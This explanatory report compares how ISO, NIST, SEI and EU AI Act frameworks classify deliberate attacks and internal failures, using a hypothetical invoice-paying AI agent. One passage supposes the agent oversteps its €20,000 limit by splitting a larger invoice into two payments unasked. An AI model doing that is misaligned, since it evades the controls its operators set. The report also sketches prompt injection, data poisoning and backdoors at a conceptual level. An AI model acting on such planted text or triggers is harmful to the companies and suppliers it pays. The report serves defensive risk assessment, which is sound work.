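# Deliberate Attacks and Internal Failures in AI Risk Assessment

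## What risk frameworks mean by threat, failure and external source

Organisations assess risk by working out what could go wrong, how likely each problem is and how bad it would be, so that they can decide what to deal with first. Those that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now do this for their AI systems. An AI system may cause harm because someone deliberately misuses it, such as a fraudster who feeds it false documents, or because the model or the people who run it make mistakes. An assessment has to cover both kinds of cause, which is difficult partly because the standards that guide these assessments give the same few words different meanings.

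The best-known general guide is *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which practitioners call ISO 31000. It applies to any type of risk in any kind of organisation. ISO says on its website that the standard is only guidance and cannot be used for certification. A third edition will replace it, and the comment period for the committee draft ended on 1 March 2026.

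### An agent that pays invoices

Definitions are easier to test on a hypothetical case. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write it) with tools that let it act on what it reads. This agent opens suppliers' emails, finds the amount and the bank account on each invoice, and pays. It handles 100,000 invoices a year, or about 400 every working day, and can pay up to €20,000 on each.

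### Risk, harm and where they come from

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. If the agent works faster than planned and the company collects more early-payment discounts, that gain is a risk in ISO's sense, just as a stolen payment is. Lawmakers and safety engineers usually mean something narrower. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. From here on, "risk" has this narrower meaning.

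The two senses of "risk" are more similar than they look. ISO's separate vocabulary of risk terms, which India's standards body adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), also defines "level of risk", the size of a risk, as a combination of consequences and likelihood. So the AI Act's "risk" is roughly ISO's "level of risk" with the good outcomes left out. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the AI-specific companion to ISO 31000, includes a note that the difference often causes confusion when people try to carry out a risk process properly.

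Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. ISO's vocabulary does not define harm. Its nearest term is "consequence", the outcome of an event that affects objectives, and in practice the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. This can change what the assessment includes. When the agent wrongly withholds a payment from a small supplier, the supplier bears most of the loss, and a company that counts only consequences for its own objectives may not record it.

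A risk source is anything that, alone or in combination with other things, can give rise to risk. Gipiškis and colleagues adopt this definition from ISO. It doesn't depend on intent, so a thief, a badly labelled training example and a tired clerk all qualify. Gipiškis and colleagues explicitly include safeguards (measures that lower the likelihood or severity of a harm) that fail. They also note that some other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same idea. ISO's vocabulary keeps both terms, defining a hazard as a source of potential harm and adding that a hazard can be a risk source. Hazard is therefore the narrower term, because it covers only bad outcomes.

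"Threat" is the word most likely to mislead, because neither of the two main reference texts limits it to people with bad intentions and what they might do, as everyday talk about security does. ISO's vocabulary defines a threat as a potential source of danger, harm or other undesirable outcome, so a flood is a threat. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines the word broadly, although it is written for computer security. It includes any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. In NIST's terms, the source of a threat can be either an intent and method aimed at exploiting a weakness or a situation and method that may exploit one by accident. An entry that reads "threat: corrupted invoice data" in an organisation's risk register (its list of risks, with the estimates, owner and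 treatment for each) could therefore describe deliberate or accidental corruption.

The weakness in NIST's description is called a vulnerability, and the general definition of this term, too, covers accidents. ISO's vocabulary describes vulnerability as the properties of a thing that make it susceptible to a risk source. One vulnerability of the invoice agent is that it reads all the text in a supplier's email, including text that looks like an instruction to the agent, which an attacker can exploit. Another may be that it relies on the total being in the same place on every invoice from a given supplier. A harmless redesign of the invoice would expose this vulnerability without any attacker.

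### The ISO 31000 process

ISO (2018) divides the work into steps. Practitioners often draw these as a sequence, but ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, with people returning to earlier steps from later ones.

The organisation first settles scope, context and criteria. The scope is what the assessment covers. For the invoice agent, that could be the model alone, or also the mailbox, the supplier database, the connection to the bank and the clerk who handles the odd cases. The context is the organisation's internal and external surroundings. The criteria specify how much risk, and of what type, the organisation may take, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will treat combinations and sequences of risks. ISO wants the criteria set at the start and revised later if needed. Setting them first matters because a team that picks its limits after seeing the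 estimates can pick limits that the estimates meet.

The next step is identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks. ISO tells organisations to include risks "whether or not their sources are under" their control, and to allow for more than one outcome from the same source. It also lists factors to consider, including vulnerabilities, signs of emerging risks, gaps in the available information, and the biases and assumptions of the people identifying the risks. Those biases and assumptions deserve attention in a company where one department thinks mainly about fraudsters and another about software bugs.

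The team then analyzes how large each risk is by studying its likelihood, its consequences, the effectiveness of existing safeguards, and the team's confidence in the results. ISO uses "likelihood" for any chance, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in words or numbers. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when their consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases. The team should record expert disagreements and any assumptions that could change the result, and report them to decision-makers.

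Evaluation compares the results with the criteria. ISO lists five possible decisions that can follow: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, keep the existing safeguards, or reconsider the objective. For the company, reconsidering the objective could mean asking whether an agent should be paying invoices at all.

ISO calls changing a risk "treatment". The company could avoid the risk by having the agent prepare payments and a person release them. It could lower the likelihood by telephoning suppliers whose bank details have changed, or lower the severity by cutting the €20,000 limit. It could also share the loss through insurance, or knowingly keep the risk as it is. Treatments can create new risks. For example, a clerk who must approve 400 payments a day may soon approve them without reading them.

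The last step, monitoring and review, takes place alongside all the others, as do consultation with the people concerned and record-keeping. ISO/IEC says this step matters especially for AI because some systems keep learning after release, customers' expectations shift, and the law keeps changing. NIST considers every risk assessment valid only for a limited time because systems and threats change.

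ISO calls the three middle steps (identification, analysis and evaluation) "risk assessment", and they are the subject here. The process is the same for attacks and failures, but an assessor finds the two kinds of cause in different ways, has different evidence about their likelihood, and has to compare them at the end. Treatment and monitoring are covered only where they change one of those judgements.

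### Deliberate or not, inside or outside

People often merge the question of whether somebody intended a harm with the question of whether its cause lay inside or outside the organisation, because they picture attackers as outsiders and accidents as their own. The division of labour between professions may also encourage this. Menon and Vidalis describe safety as protection from accidental failures and security as protection from malicious attack, and observe that the two fields use different assessment techniques and different criteria for accepting a risk. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared what safety and security mean in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Two risk registers that both have separate sheets for "security" and "safety" may therefore divide their risks differently.

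Kept apart, the two questions give four combinations.

| | Cause outside the organisation | Cause inside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A stranger emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs the agent to pay a different account. | An employee copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and sells them. |
| **Not deliberate** | A supplier changes its invoice format without notice, and the agent reads the customer number as the amount due. | The model misreads €1,840 as €18,400 and pays it. |

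The top row holds the attacks, which are deliberate acts meant to make an AI system behave, fail or reveal something against the interests of its operator or users. The bottom right cell holds the internal failures, which are unintended harms arising from the system's or the organisation's own workings. The €20,000 limit would not stop the one in the table, because €18,400 is below it. The supplier's new format, in the remaining cell, is neither an attack nor an internal failure. An assessor who lists only those two categories will leave it out, and will probably discover it only when the payments go wrong.

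An example from NIST shows the same thing for a single event in ordinary computing. A server can go down because of a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm it), a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. If the attack comes from strangers and the power from the public grid, these five causes fill all four cells, but users see the same outage each time. The cell depends on the cause, which is rarely clear from the harm alone.

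"Adversarial" and "external" therefore both apply in one cell of the table, while only one of them applies in two others. Much of what lies outside an organisation is not hostile to it. ISO/IEC's list of what an organisation working with AI should consider in its external context includes legal requirements, technology trends, stakeholders' expectations, and contracts over training data. Adversaries can also be inside the organisation, like the employee with the weights. A company that treats "external" as a synonym for "adversarial" is apt to overlook both theft by its own employees and risks from well-meaning suppliers. Some events, such as an employee acting on a stranger's lie, don't fit neatly into any cell.

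In the table, "deliberate" means that someone intends the harm, or at least intends to act against the interests of the operator or users. An engineer who knowingly skips a check on the agent to meet a deadline still wants the agent to work, so the overpayment that follows is an internal failure. "Inside" means inside the organisation, not the software. If the company rents its model from a developer, the model is at the centre of the system but comes from another firm, whose staff the company can neither supervise nor discipline. It helps for an assessor to write down which boundary she means, because colleagues who take "inside" to mean inside the software will sort the same causes differently.

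### Attack and misuse

Attacking an AI system is also different from misusing one. Misuse means using a working AI system as a tool to harm others, rather than targeting the system itself. Suppose a fraudster asks a public chatbot to write a convincing invoice from a supplier that does not exist, then sends it to a company whose AI agent can make payments. He has misused the chatbot, which worked normally, and attacked the company's agent by trying to make it pay money the company does not owe. The chatbot's developer would record the episode as misuse and the company would record it as an attack, and both would be right. Misuse can also start inside the company, for example when an employee authorized to instruct the agent has it send threatening payment demands to people who owe nothing.

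The fraudster's invoice contains no technical trick, and older definitions from computer security fit it poorly. VALU3S (2021), a European research consortium, adopted a typical definition, in which an attack is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it. Anyone may send email to the company's invoice address, so the fraudster needs no unauthorised access and relies instead on the agent treating what it reads as true. For systems that act on ordinary language, the sender's aim is a better test of whether something is an attack than the method used.

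Some attacks do depend on how AI models work, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a taxonomy of them for NIST. Three terms recur in almost every discussion:

- Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions, like the hidden text in the stranger's invoice.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training data in order to change how the trained model behaves, for instance by slipping doctored invoices into the examples from which the agent learns what a normal payment looks like.
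- A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain reference number that makes the agent approve any invoice carrying it.

Prompt injection works on a model already in use, while poisoning happens during training, before the company processes any invoices. An attacker plants a backdoor during training and sets it off once the model is in use, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. In slides for a NIST presentation, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001% of the training data, or one item in 100,000, can be enough to induce failures. He adds that publicly downloadable models make backdoor attacks easier. If the invoice company builds its agent on such a model, the agent could contain a backdoor planted by someone who has never heard of the company.

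## Where ISO and NIST frameworks place deliberate attacks

A company assessing the risks of its invoice agent will usually take its categories from a published framework. Some frameworks list attackers as a separate entry with its own ratings, while others mention security only as a goal, so the assessor has to think of the attacks herself.

### Four types of threat source

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, September 2012) gives the most detailed treatment. NIST withdrew the earlier edition, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), when the revision came out, but it is still online as a historical document.

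NIST divides threat sources into four types. The examples in the table come from the invoice company.

| Type | What it covers | Example | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial** | People, groups, organisations or states that try to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers and data | A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions. | Capability, intent and targeting |
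| **Accidental** | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | A clerk types a wrong account number into the supplier database. | Range of effects |
| **Structural** | Equipment or software that fails through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside its expected limits | The server runs out of storage, and the agent loses track of which invoices it has paid. | Range of effects |
| **Environmental** | Disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation does not control | A power cut stops all payments for two days. | Range of effects |

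The adversarial type depends on intent, not on whether the attacker is inside or outside the organization. NIST's list of adversaries includes outsiders, three grades of insider, competitors, partners, customers and suppliers. The stranger with the doctored invoice and the employee who sells the model's weights are therefore both adversarial. A supplier that deliberately pads its bills is too, but one that changes its invoice format without notice is not.

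NIST lists bombing under environmental sources, next to floods and earthquakes, even though it is deliberate. This is probably because a bomber isn't exploiting anyone's dependence on computers, and a company has about as little power to prevent a bombing as an earthquake. But an assessor who follows the list will rate a bombing by its range of effects, without considering who might do it or why. That could matter a good deal to the owner of a data centre near a war, though it hardly matters for an invoice agent.

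The list dates from 2012 and, unsurprisingly, also fits AI errors badly. When the agent reads €1,840 as €18,400, nobody has made a mistake in their everyday work, so the error isn't accidental in NIST's sense. Structural is the nearest type, but the software has not aged or run out of resources, and the invoice is ordinary.

An agent that oversteps its limits is even harder to classify. Suppose it receives a genuine invoice for €30,000, above its €20,000 limit, and splits the sum into two payments of €15,000 without being told to. Nobody attacked it and nothing broke. US agencies now call significant events of this sort "control incidents". NIST offers its list as a starting point for organisations to adapt, so the company can add a fifth type for what the model does by itself. If it keeps four, it should at least write down that "structural" includes the model's own errors and actions, or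 colleagues will classify them differently.

The NIST guide also covers misuse, because it counts threats that someone directs through an organisation against others. Its examples of harm include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. The company's assessment should therefore cover the case of an employee who has the agent send threatening payment demands to strangers, even if the company loses nothing.

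### Why attackers get different ratings

In NIST's approach, the characteristics an assessor rates depend on the type of threat source. A storm has no intentions, and a clerk who mistypes an account number did not choose the victim, so for these sources the assessor rates only how far the effects would reach and estimates likelihood from historical evidence and other data. Past data is a weaker guide to attackers, who may do something for the first time. The assessor therefore rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, and uses these ratings to judge how likely an attempt is. The assessor also considers capability when judging whether the attempt would succeed.

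The two sets of ratings therefore measure different things. Capability, intent and targeting mostly inform the likelihood of an attack, whereas range of effects describes the size of an accident. A "High" for an attacker's capability is not equivalent to a "High" for an outage's range of effects.

All four scales have the same five levels, from Very Low to Very High, with optional scores from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The targeting scale is the easiest to apply. A man who sends the same doctored invoice to every company he thinks uses a payment agent would rate Low, because he targets a class of organisations and takes whatever opportunity comes up. A former employee who has studied the company's suppliers and knows which clerk handles unusual cases would rate High.

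NIST's intent scale combines how much damage an attacker wants to do with how carefully he hides. The top level describes an adversary who wants to cripple or destroy one of the organisation's core functions. A level near the bottom describes one who wants to get at sensitive information or take over computing resources and doesn't care whether anyone notices. A thief who wants €19,000 and will be gone by the time the company finds out probably rates Low, even if he is certain to try. An assessor who reads "intent: Low" as "unlikely to attack" will therefore badly misjudge the threat. NIST invites organisations to adapt its scales, so for a system that handles money, it would be sensible to rate intent by how much an attacker stands to gain and how determined he is.

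Range of effects has a similar problem. NIST measures it by the share of the organisation's computing resources involved and whether any of them are critical. The misread invoice leads to a €16,560 overpayment but involves almost no computing resources, so it rates Very Low. A faulty update that garbled every total would rate far higher. NIST counts financial loss later, on a separate impact scale. The source rating is only an early filter, and nobody should quote it as the size of the risk.

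### Separate forms, one scale of risk

NIST supplies a 13-column form for attacks and an 11-column form for all other causes. The difference arises because the attack form uses three columns to rate the source and the other form uses one. The assessor estimates the likelihood that someone starts an attack on the first form, and the likelihood that an accident occurs on the second. Both forms then have columns for the weaknesses involved, the likelihood that the event does harm once it has begun, the overall likelihood and the impact. They also use the same five-level scale for the final level of risk, so the company can put attacks and failures into one register. It is harder to judge whether a "Moderate" on one form represents the same risk as a "Moderate" on the other, which is a question about ranking.

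Some events belong on both forms. The agent may send a supplier's payment to the wrong account because a fraudster changed the details or because a clerk mistyped them. If the company fills in only the attack form, it will underestimate how often payments go to the wrong account, and it may buy fraud detection when a second check of new entries would have caught more cases.

Both forms also have a column for relevance, where assessors can rule out attacks early. If an event doesn't meet the organisation's criteria for relevance, the assessor leaves the rest of the row blank. NIST lets organisations set those criteria. They may consider every possible event, or only events that they or their peers have already seen. They may also rule out an attack if they have identified no adversary capable of it.

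These cuts keep the list manageable, but they are risky for a new kind of system. Few companies have run payment agents for long, so the fact that nobody has seen an attack yet is weak evidence that nobody will try it. Attackers' capabilities also change. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for a working group on a newer document, notes that AI will make it easier for attackers to obtain other people's logins. A company that removed an attack from its list last year because it seemed too difficult should reconsider it.

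NIST SP 800-30 prescribes no formula for combining the ratings and no minimum level of rigour. It also lets the organisation choose whether an assessment covers all types of threat source, only adversaries, or a single kind of adversary, such as trusted insiders. Two companies can therefore both follow the guide correctly and produce one register with no failures and another with no attacks. Anyone judging such an assessment should read its statement of scope before its results.

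### The SEI taxonomy and its "external events"

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published an alternative list in *A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010). The taxonomy sorts risks into four classes: actions of people, systems and technology failures, failed internal processes, and external events. These classes derive from the way banks define operational risk under Basel II, a set of international banking rules.

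Cebula and Young class deliberate acts, including hacking, as actions of people, and state that this class includes outsiders as well as insiders. Their separate class of external events covers disasters, legal issues, business conditions, and services such as electricity and transport. The exception is terrorism, which they count as a form of unrest and list among the disasters, much as NIST does with bombing.

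Cebula and Young divide deliberate acts into fraud, sabotage, theft and vandalism. A doctored invoice is fraud, and copying a model's weights to sell them is theft. Data poisoning is closest to sabotage, though Cebula and Young say sabotage generally comes from somebody with inside knowledge. Someone who plants bad data in the training set of a model that anyone can download may know nothing about the companies that will use it.

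The four headings are a small part of the list of 57. Most of the others cover how organisations and their equipment fail without being attacked, and their distinctions are finer than NIST's. Suppose a clerk is meant to telephone any supplier whose bank details change. If she knows this but skips the call because she is in a hurry, Cebula and Young call it an omission. If nobody taught her the procedure and she does the wrong thing, they call it an error. The company loses the same money in both cases, but training would only help with the error.

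The two lists also classify bad procedures differently. If the company has never decided who should check changed bank details, the SEI taxonomy treats that gap as a source of risk in its own right, under failed internal processes. NIST would call it a vulnerability, because its examples of vulnerabilities include poorly defined processes and weak governance. Both classifications are reasonable, but a team that merges the lists without noticing the difference may count the same gap twice, once as a cause and once as a weakness that another cause exploits.

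Cebula and Young acknowledge that a risk in one class can trigger a risk in another, such as a software failure caused by wrong security settings, which somebody may have chosen by mistake or on purpose. The assessor then records the event under several headings, but doesn't record how likely or severe it is, because the taxonomy is only a tool for finding risks.

But it does help with safeguards. Cebula and Young match their headings to an older edition of NIST's catalogue of security controls, and many of the controls, including separation of duties, appear against both inadvertent and deliberate acts. If one clerk enters new bank details and another has to approve them, the company is better protected against both typing errors and a clerk who enters her own account.

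A list that covers both kinds of cause has a practical benefit. Many security teams already have detailed catalogues of attacks, and Launius (2020), in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, mentions one with 508 terms. He argues that an organisation has to merge such material with human mistakes and environmental threats before its leaders can see the overall level of risk. He also warns that a team new to risk assessment can halt the process by listing every possible hazard, and he wants no more than ten categories at the top level. The SEI list is well within that limit, but its four headings for deliberate acts are too few for an AI agent, and the company would need to add prompt injection and data poisoning beneath them.

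### Security as an objective in ISO's AI standards

ISO/IEC 23894 is the AI companion to ISO 31000. It follows the older standard clause by clause and adds guidance on AI where the committee thought it necessary. Two annexes, one listing common objectives for AI and the other common risk sources, look most useful for an assessor. ISO/IEC marks both as informative, which means they impose no requirements.

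The American National Standards Institute gives the headings of both lists in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an introduction to the standard. Security is one of eleven objectives, along with safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. The seven risk sources are:

- how complex the system's surroundings are
- how hard it is to see and explain what the system does
- level of automation
- problems specific to machine learning
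- faults in the hardware
- problems at any stage of the system's life cycle
- how mature the technology is

None of these headings mentions attacks or attackers. Data poisoning could go under machine learning, but prompt injection has no obvious place. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore covers deliberate attacks mainly as threats to the security objective. An assessor who works down the list of risk sources may never think of the fraudster. Starting with the objectives and asking what could defeat each one should bring him to mind quickly.

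The seven headings make more sense as a list of conditions that let other things go wrong. For example, "level of automation" matters because an agent that pays invoices without a clerk's approval will pay both misread and fraudulent ones. For each heading, the company can ask what might go wrong by accident and what somebody could do on purpose.

Unlike the general risk standard, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) has a clause with attacks on AI in its heading, "AI model attacks: adversarial machine learning". It is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose failure could hurt people.

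ISO/IEC 23894 gives more guidance on evidence, warning that historical information about AI may be scarce and that expectations can change fast. It tells organisations to set up ways of noticing emerging risks, uses and "actors" related to AI systems, and "actors" could include new kinds of attacker. It also notes that contracts and intellectual property can prevent a developer from tracking how customers use its system, and says the developer should record such restrictions in its risk process. For example, if a firm rents a model to the invoice company under a contract that stops it from seeing the emails the agent reads, the firm can't know how often someone is trying to manipulate the agent, and it should say so in its assessment.

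ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews with which an organisation governs its AI. Companies can seek certification against it, which they cannot do with ISO 31000. Its informative annex uses the same headings for objectives and risk sources as ISO/IEC 23894, so a certificate is not by itself evidence that anyone has listed the attacks. A separate project, ISO/IEC 27090, covers security threats to AI systems and is much closer to the missing guidance on attacks. It can still change if it is a draft, and ISO's catalogue lists its current stage.

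### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's general framework for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0, 2023), is voluntary and applies to any sector. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be reliable, safe, fair, and "secure and resilient". It should also protect privacy and give results that people can understand, and its operators should be open about it and accountable for what it does. The framework treats an attack as a threat to the "secure and resilient" characteristic.

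A successful attack seldom affects only the security characteristic. Hidden text in an invoice that makes the agent pay a stranger also makes the agent unreliable. If the text makes the agent reveal other suppliers' bank details, it harms privacy too. The company should therefore look for attacks under every characteristic. It should also look for its own mistakes under security, because a badly configured mailbox may do as much harm as an attacker.

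The framework's core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The other three apply to particular systems. Map covers understanding the setting and its risks, measure covers assessing those risks, and manage covers acting on them. Each function breaks down into outcomes. Map 5.1 concerns the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on evidence such as expected use, past use of similar systems and public incident reports. Measure 2.6 covers regular evaluation for safety risks, and Measure 2.7 covers evaluating and documenting security and resilience.

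A company that follows these outcomes will have written evidence about both attacks and failures, but no scale for rating attackers and no rule for comparing the results of its safety tests with those of its security tests. The evidence in Map 5.1 also suits failures better than attacks. A company can learn a good deal from past use of similar systems about how often an agent misreads totals, but less about a fraudster who changes his method when the old one stops working. In its summary of the framework, NIST characterises AI risks by duration, probability, breadth and impact, but not by whether somebody intended the harm.

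NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST, among other things, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes requires NIST to alter the framework's security content. NIST has said only that a revision is in progress, so an assessment that relies on the framework should state that it used version 1.0.

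### Secure, Defend and Thwart

NIST is also writing a document specifically about AI and cybersecurity. Its starting point is the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes for organisations to aim at. A "profile" adapts that list to a particular purpose. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas:

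- Secure is about protecting the components of AI systems.
- Defend is about using AI for the organisation's own cyber defence.
- Thwart is about countering attacks in which the attacker uses AI.

Deliberate attacks therefore appear in two places, depending on the AI's role. If a fraudster sends hidden instructions to the invoice agent, the company's AI is the target and the attack belongs under Secure. If he uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter to a human clerk, he is misusing somebody else's AI and the attack belongs under Thwart. An invoice written by a chatbot to fool the agent belongs under both. Because the profile covers cybersecurity, it largely excludes errors that no attacker caused, such as the agent misreading an invoice or a defensive tool locking a real clerk out of the payment system because she logged in at an unusual hour.

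In its 2026 working sessions, NIST considered how all three areas apply to one outcome, which is that an organisation manages the identities and logins of its authorised users, services and hardware. Under Secure, an AI system may need its own login so that the organisation can trace what it did. Under Defend, AI may spot misuse of a login that older rules would miss. Under Thwart, ordinary security practice still applies, but AI makes logins easier to steal. For the invoice company, the advice under Secure is probably the most valuable. If the agent and the clerk share a login to the bank, nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a payment, let alone whether it was an attack or a mistake.

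The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. Commenters asked NIST to define the levels more clearly and explain how it had chosen them. NIST then presented four options: keep three levels and define them better, add a fourth, drop priorities, or replace them with a rating of how far AI changes ordinary security practice. In the slides, the example about logins has priority 1 under Secure if NIST keeps the three levels, but "Minimal" if NIST adopts the replacement. The labels differ because they measure different things. Neither is an estimate of risk, so an assessor shouldn't copy them into a risk register as risk ratings.

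The profile is still some way from final. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as reviewing comments. (The new name reflects the US government's switch from "AI" to "SI", for "super intelligence".) According to the roadmap in the slides, an initial public draft and a third workshop come next, then possibly a second public draft, and then the final text. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records some of the points participants raised about the preliminary draft in January, including how stable the profile will be over time, how attackers can reach AI systems, and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy.

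NIST is also preparing a companion series, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay is a selection of security controls for one type of system, and the plan for 2026 and early 2027 includes a volume on AI agents. For the volume on predictive AI, which is the furthest along, the NIST slides describe a "notional" risk assessment of a typical use, with attacks taken from the agency's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. A similar assessment in the future volume on agents could save the invoice company a lot of work. But a typical agent may not have access to a bank account, and NIST assumes that organisations using the overlays already have a risk strategy and a working set of ordinary controls, so the overlays can't replace the company's own assessment.

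### Which framework to use

| Framework | Where a deliberate attack enters | What the assessor records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST SP 800-30** | Adversarial threat sources; bombing is environmental | Possible attackers and their ratings, weaknesses, likelihood, impact, level of risk | How to combine ratings; whether to cover all four types |
| **SEI taxonomy** | Deliberate actions of people; terrorism is an external event | The headings that apply to each risk | Who the attacker is; likelihood and severity |
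| **ISO/IEC 23894** | A threat to the security objective | Risks, their sources and their consequences, as under ISO 31000 | Which attacks to consider; how to rate attackers |
| **NIST AI RMF 1.0** | A threat to "secure and resilient" | Likelihood and size of impacts; results of safety and security evaluations | Scales for either kind of cause; how to compare them |
| **Cyber AI Profile (draft)** | Secure and Thwart | Current security practices and the gaps in them | Likelihood of attack; most internal failures; the priority scheme |

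SP 800-30 is the best base for assessing a single system such as the invoice agent. It is old and its examples come from ordinary computing, but it is the only one of the five that has separate forms for attacks and failures and a common scale for rating the resulting risks. The company should rewrite the intent and range-of-effects scales before using them, and decide where to record the model's own errors.

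The SEI taxonomy works well as a checklist alongside it, particularly when the team consists of security specialists who can name many attacks but few of their own organisation's bad practices. A team made up mainly of the engineers who built the agent is more likely to overlook attacks, so NIST's list of adversaries is the better prompt for them.

ISO/IEC 23894 suits an organisation that already manages risk under ISO 31000 and wants to handle AI through the same process. The organisation should add a heading for deliberate attacks to the standard's seven risk sources. The AI RMF is most useful early on, for noticing harms such as unfairness or loss of privacy that a security guide would cover briefly or not at all. The Cyber AI Profile is useful later, when the organisation has ranked its risks and is choosing safeguards. Until NIST finishes the profile, the organisation should treat it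 as a source of ideas.

Many organisations will end up using more than one of these frameworks, often because a customer or regulator asks for a particular one. It helps to keep a single risk register and note beside each entry whether it assumes that somebody intends harm. The organisation can then sort the same entries into whichever framework the customer prefers without reassessing the agent.

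## What EU law and AI developers' safety frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act is law, unlike the ISO and NIST frameworks. It covers deliberate attacks under two separate duties, one to manage risk and one to keep the system secure. The developers of the most capable models also publish their own safety frameworks, partly to comply with the Act, and these frameworks divide attacks in yet another way.

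### When the invoice agent becomes high-risk

Many of the Act's detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products that EU safety law already regulates. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use, so the company does not have to assess its invoice agent under these rules.

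The agent could easily become high-risk. If the company also had it count the errors it finds in each clerk's work and rank the clerks for promotion, the agent would be evaluating workers' performance, which is on the list of high-risk uses. The company would then be the "provider", the party responsible for meeting Articles 9 and 15, because it built the agent and runs it under its own name.

### Article 9 and foreseeable misuse

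Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", along with any others that appear in data collected after release. It must address these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

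The Act defines "misuse" as any use outside the intended purpose, whether or not it is deliberate, that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manager who uses the promotion ranking to decide whom to dismiss is misusing the agent in this sense, even if he thinks the ranking is meant for that.

It is less clear whether "misuse" covers an attack on a system that everyone else is using properly. Suppose a clerk hides text in a scanned invoice to make the agent blame a colleague for the clerk's own errors. The clerk isn't really using the agent, but the agent is reading invoices as the company intended. The attack is therefore a foreseeable risk of intended use, and Article 9 covers it whether or not it counts as misuse.

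Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fraudster who steals €19,000 from the company would usually fall outside it, even if he is the company's main worry. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. An assessment written only to satisfy Article 9 would therefore omit many of the risks that belong in the company's own risk register.

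### Article 15 and unauthorised third parties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. The robustness rule addresses internal failures and accidents by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or in their surroundings. Under the cybersecurity rule, which addresses attacks, systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses in them to change what they produce, how well they work or what they are used for.

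The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official page on the provision, summarises the security rule as a duty to prevent cyberattacks, with solutions suited to the system's risks and context. The Act itself is broader than "prevent". Where appropriate, providers also need measures to detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists the following:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components that the provider uses in training
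- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which could include getting the agent to reveal suppliers' bank details
- model flaws

The last item is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, not an attack itself. The list does not include prompt injection by name, though it is probably the most obvious attack on the invoice agent. The closest item is adversarial examples, since hidden text that redirects a payment is an input designed to make the model do the wrong thing. An assessor who uses the list as a checklist should add prompt injection, because colleagues who know "adversarial examples" from image recognition may think only of altered pictures.

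"Unauthorised third parties" is narrower than "adversaries". The clerk who hides text in a scan is an employee, and a database administrator who changes the rankings has a valid login. Someone could argue that neither is a third party, or that both are unauthorised because nobody allowed them to change the results. The company doesn't need to settle this, because malicious insiders' acts also threaten the clerks' rights. It can therefore assess them under Article 9 and protect the agent against them as it would against any other attacker.

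### One assessment for both duties

Articles 9 and 15 depend on each other. Article 15 requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and providers identify those risks through the work that Article 9 requires. A security team that chooses its measures before the risks are identified cannot show that they are sufficient. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect one another when they choose measures.

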